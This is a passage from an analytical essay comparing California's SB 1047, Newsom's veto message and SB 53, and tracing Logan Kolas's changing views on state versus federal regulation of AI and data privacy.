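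These complaints would lead to different laws. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a law should cover more models, but a law based on use would exempt a large model doing harmless work. The complaint about use also fits SB 1047 rather poorly. The bill's duties concerned catastrophes, and someone who wanted help with a biological weapon might get it from a general chatbot, which few people would call a high-risk setting. The point about small models is fair, but it is a better argument for widening the bill than for leaving the largest models without rules.

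### The veto message beside the letter

Newsom disagreed with the letter on precaution. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and called for safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and severe consequences for "bad actors". He did not discuss in his veto message whether developers should be held responsible for other people's misuse of their models. The bill no longer contained the exemption and the perjury penalty criticized in the letter.

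Newsom touched only lightly on the economic objection in his veto message. He noted that most of the world's leading AI companies were in California and warned that the bill might curtail innovation, but he did not predict that companies would leave or mention compliance costs or the state budget.

Both texts criticize the definition of a covered model. The letter objects that a competitor could train a similar model more cheaply and unfairly escape the rules, while Newsom's concern was that a model outside the rules might be dangerous. A test based on what models can do, regardless of their size, might satisfy Newsom, but it could apply to many more companies and add to the costs criticized in the letter.

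Open-source models, the subject of the letter's fourth objection, do not appear in the message at all.

The letter and Newsom's veto message conflict most clearly over whether California should act alone. The letter warned that the bill would make the state "an unfortunate outlier". Newsom replied to such critics that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, as long as it was based on evidence. He also rejected the view that the state had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. The message names none of the bill's opponents, and its partial overlap with the letter is no evidence that the letter influenced his decision.

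Neither Kolas nor the American Consumer Institute appears to have published a response to the veto. The European Audiovisual Observatory records that Daniel Castro, who signed the letter for the Center for Data Innovation, responded in a statement for the center's parent organization, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). ITIF's *Governor Newsom's Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024) called the remark about a California-only approach "misguided" and urged Congress to preempt, or override, future state AI laws. Nathan Calvin, speaking for one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement that Senator Scott Wiener's office published.

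### What SB 53 kept and dropped

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he proposed a group of researchers to work out rules for a future bill. Fortune (2024) reported that Fei-Fei Li, a vocal opponent of SB 1047, would lead it. The group's March 2025 report became the basis of SB 53, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Wiener was again the author, and two of SB 1047's sponsors, Economic Security California Action and Encode (formerly Encode Justice), backed the new bill. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45–7, according to the California Legislature, compared with 48–16 for SB 1047. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

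| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of computing | Above 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish a protocol that meets the standard of reasonable care | Write, follow and publish a framework, with no set standard |
| Risky releases | Banned if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | No ban |
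| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Full shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblower protection and CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 also regulates fewer kinds of businesses. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that it applies only to developers, while SB 1047 placed duties on computing providers and auditors as well.

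The new law removed most of what the letter had objected to. The Carnegie Endowment named developer liability as one of the controversial parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 and similar bills in New York and Michigan left out. A developer now chooses its own safety measures and can be fined for breaking its published promises. Suppose that Alder, the imaginary company whose published model someone used to attack a power grid, had more than $500 million in revenue. To penalize Alder under SB 53, the state would have to show that it had broken its own framework, misled the public or failed to report something; the damage alone would not be enough. Each violation could cost Alder up to $1 million. A careless release could have cost it $20 million plus damages under SB 1047.

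That also answers much of the objection about open-source models, because a developer can publish the weights without first meeting a legal test of reasonable risk. The developer is still subject to ordinary negligence law.

The threshold is also simpler. It has no dollar test for computing, so a competitor can't escape the law by training the same model after prices have fallen. The revenue test creates a different inequality, since a startup and a large company that train identical models have different duties. But this favors small companies, whose costs were a concern in the letter, and companies already track their revenue. The startup would still have to report serious incidents, because the California Legislature applied that duty to every developer of a frontier model.

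SB 53 did less to address Newsom's own objection. It still selects models by the computing power used to train them, a criterion he had criticized in his veto message, regardless of how they are used. However, a crude threshold matters less when crossing it requires developers to publish a plan than when it can stop a release.

SB 53 also did not address the letter's complaint that California was getting ahead of national policy, which is the one Kolas has pursued since.

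### Kolas on state AI laws in 2026

In early 2026 Kolas co-wrote R Street's *AI Policy Contagion*, which criticizes New York for having "followed California" in regulating the companies that develop the largest models. The post argues that catastrophic risks, such as those from biological or nuclear weapons, are "best left to federal policymakers", who have more information and the security clearances to weigh the tradeoffs. This seems to be the closest Kolas has come to publicly judging SB 53, although the post doesn't name the law.

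The argument about clearances has some merit, because judging how much a model would help someone build a weapon may require classified knowledge that a state official doesn't have. It would have been a good argument against SB 1047, under which the Attorney General and the courts might have had to decide whether a developer had left an unreasonable risk. It is weaker against SB 53, under which developers set their own limits and the state mainly checks that they disclose and follow them.

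It is also in tension with what Kolas wrote about federal regulation two years earlier. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to collect safety test results from companies developing powerful models, along with details of how they protected the weights, the sort of information federal officials would need to weigh catastrophic risks. In April 2024, Hederman and Kolas criticized the order's mandates and predicted that red tape would "strangle" AI development. They objected partly because Congress had handed its job to "unelected bureaucrats", so Kolas can consistently prefer a law passed by Congress to both the order and SB 53. But the 2026 post does not specify what such a law should require of frontier developers.

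*The AI Terrible Ten*, the American Consumer Institute's ranking of bad state policies, which the post calls "our report", also covers frontier models. It ranks New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act seventh, with Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination first and a Hawaii proposal based on the precautionary principle second. The report calls a national policy framework the ideal solution.

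On 28 January 2026, Kolas and 42 others signed Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a letter asking Congress to temporarily override certain state AI laws while it worked on a national framework. Five of the other signers had also signed the 2024 letter against SB 1047: Neil Chilson, Nathan Leamer, Jessica Melugin, Vance Ginn and Adam Thierer.

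The new letter makes a broader economic case than the old one. It argues that conflicting state rules raise compliance costs and consumer prices, and that startups suffer most because they can't absorb the expense. It also argues that a few states could end up setting national standards, which would be undemocratic. It doesn't specify which state laws Congress should override or for how long, so it is unclear whether SB 53 would be overridden.

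The short, undated notice *"Big-Government Federalism" and Artificial Intelligence* quotes a blog post in which Kolas expressed the same hostility to state regulation. American AI companies enjoy many advantages, he wrote, but "big-government federalism erodes these advantages at every turn". In April 2026, Ginn interviewed Kolas in *AI Regulation Is Going Off the Rails with Logan Kolas* (Ginn, 2026). The host's written summary of the conversation warns of a patchwork of state rules, cites existing laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection against the idea that AI is unregulated, and recommends regulatory sandboxes and rules that don't single out particular technologies.

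Hederman and Kolas had made the point about existing law before, arguing in 2024 that credit and lending laws already governed some uses of AI. This is a reasonable objection to a special AI law against unfair lending decisions, but a much weaker one to SB 1047 or SB 53, because fraud and discrimination laws do little about a model that helps someone make a weapon.

Kolas objects to the patchwork of state AI laws, but Hayden (2026) challenges that description of state AI policy in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a study for the Institute for Family Studies. Hayden also notes that two attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws failed before the White House published its own framework in March 2026. When two members of the House proposed another preemption bill, more than 130 organizations signed a letter against it, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption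 Bill* (2026).

### The earlier position on data privacy

Kolas had been much friendlier to state legislation on data privacy. In December 2021, as an analyst at the Buckeye Institute, Kolas told an Ohio House committee that Congress had left states "to fill the void" and that Ohio's privacy bill did so "admirably", according to The Star News Network's *Buckeye Institute Testifies Before Ohio House Committee on Privacy Bill* (2021). The written testimony, The Buckeye Institute's *Policies in House Bill 376 Offer a Smarter Way* (2021), also recommended aligning the bill with other states' rules.

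Kolas was the sole author of the fuller version of this argument, The Buckeye Institute's *A Federalism Opportunity in A Congressional Failure* (2023). Kolas wrote that a federal law "would be optimal", but only if it was clear and concise and limited the power of the agencies enforcing it. Without one, states could form compacts to enforce identical rules, or closely copy an existing law, as they had with the Uniform Commercial Code, which standardized much of American business law. Kolas argued that even small differences were costly. Montana had lowered the threshold for its privacy law from the usual 100,000 consumers to 50,000 to suit its small population, which gave companies another set of rules to follow.

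In *Key Principles for State Data Privacy Laws*, Kolas (2023) supported narrowly written state privacy laws enforced by attorneys general, but opposed mandatory risk assessments as too costly. Companies that followed best practices from the National Institute of Standards and Technology would instead have a legal defense. SB 1047 gave enforcement to the Attorney General, but it required risk assessments and offered no guaranteed defense to developers who followed recognized standards. Kolas could therefore have opposed the bill on these principles without objecting to state legislation in general.

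The call for federal preemption is also consistent with the 2023 brief, which warned of rising costs without a federal standard that overrode state laws. But the advice about what to do until Congress acts has changed. Kolas wanted states to go ahead with privacy rules in the meantime, while the January 2026 letter asks Congress to block some state AI laws first and write the national rules later. In October 2023, The Buckeye Institute argued in The Hill that Congress "cannot be trusted" to pass responsible privacy rules, which is a reason to worry that a temporary block on state AI laws might last a long time.

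Kolas could answer that the two cases differ. Twelve states had already passed broad privacy laws by August 2023, so it was too late to prevent a patchwork, while AI is newer and states might lock in rules before anyone understands the technology. Kolas also still supports some state legislation. The R Street post recommends that states pass "right to compute" laws, which require any restriction on computing to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. It also recommends that states set up "learning laboratories" to review outdated rules.

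Kolas's statements about states copying one another's laws are harder to reconcile. In 2023 Kolas urged states to borrow one another's wording, and was open to some of them joining a privacy compact led by California. In 2026, when New York followed California on frontier models, Kolas and a co-author called it "contagion". CSIS notes that New York's law differs from California's in requiring incident reports within 72 hours and in lacking protection for whistleblowers. By the reasoning of the privacy brief, New York should have copied California more closely. Kolas prefers to leave these risks to Washington, which shows that the objection is to states regulating frontier models at all, even if their laws are identical.
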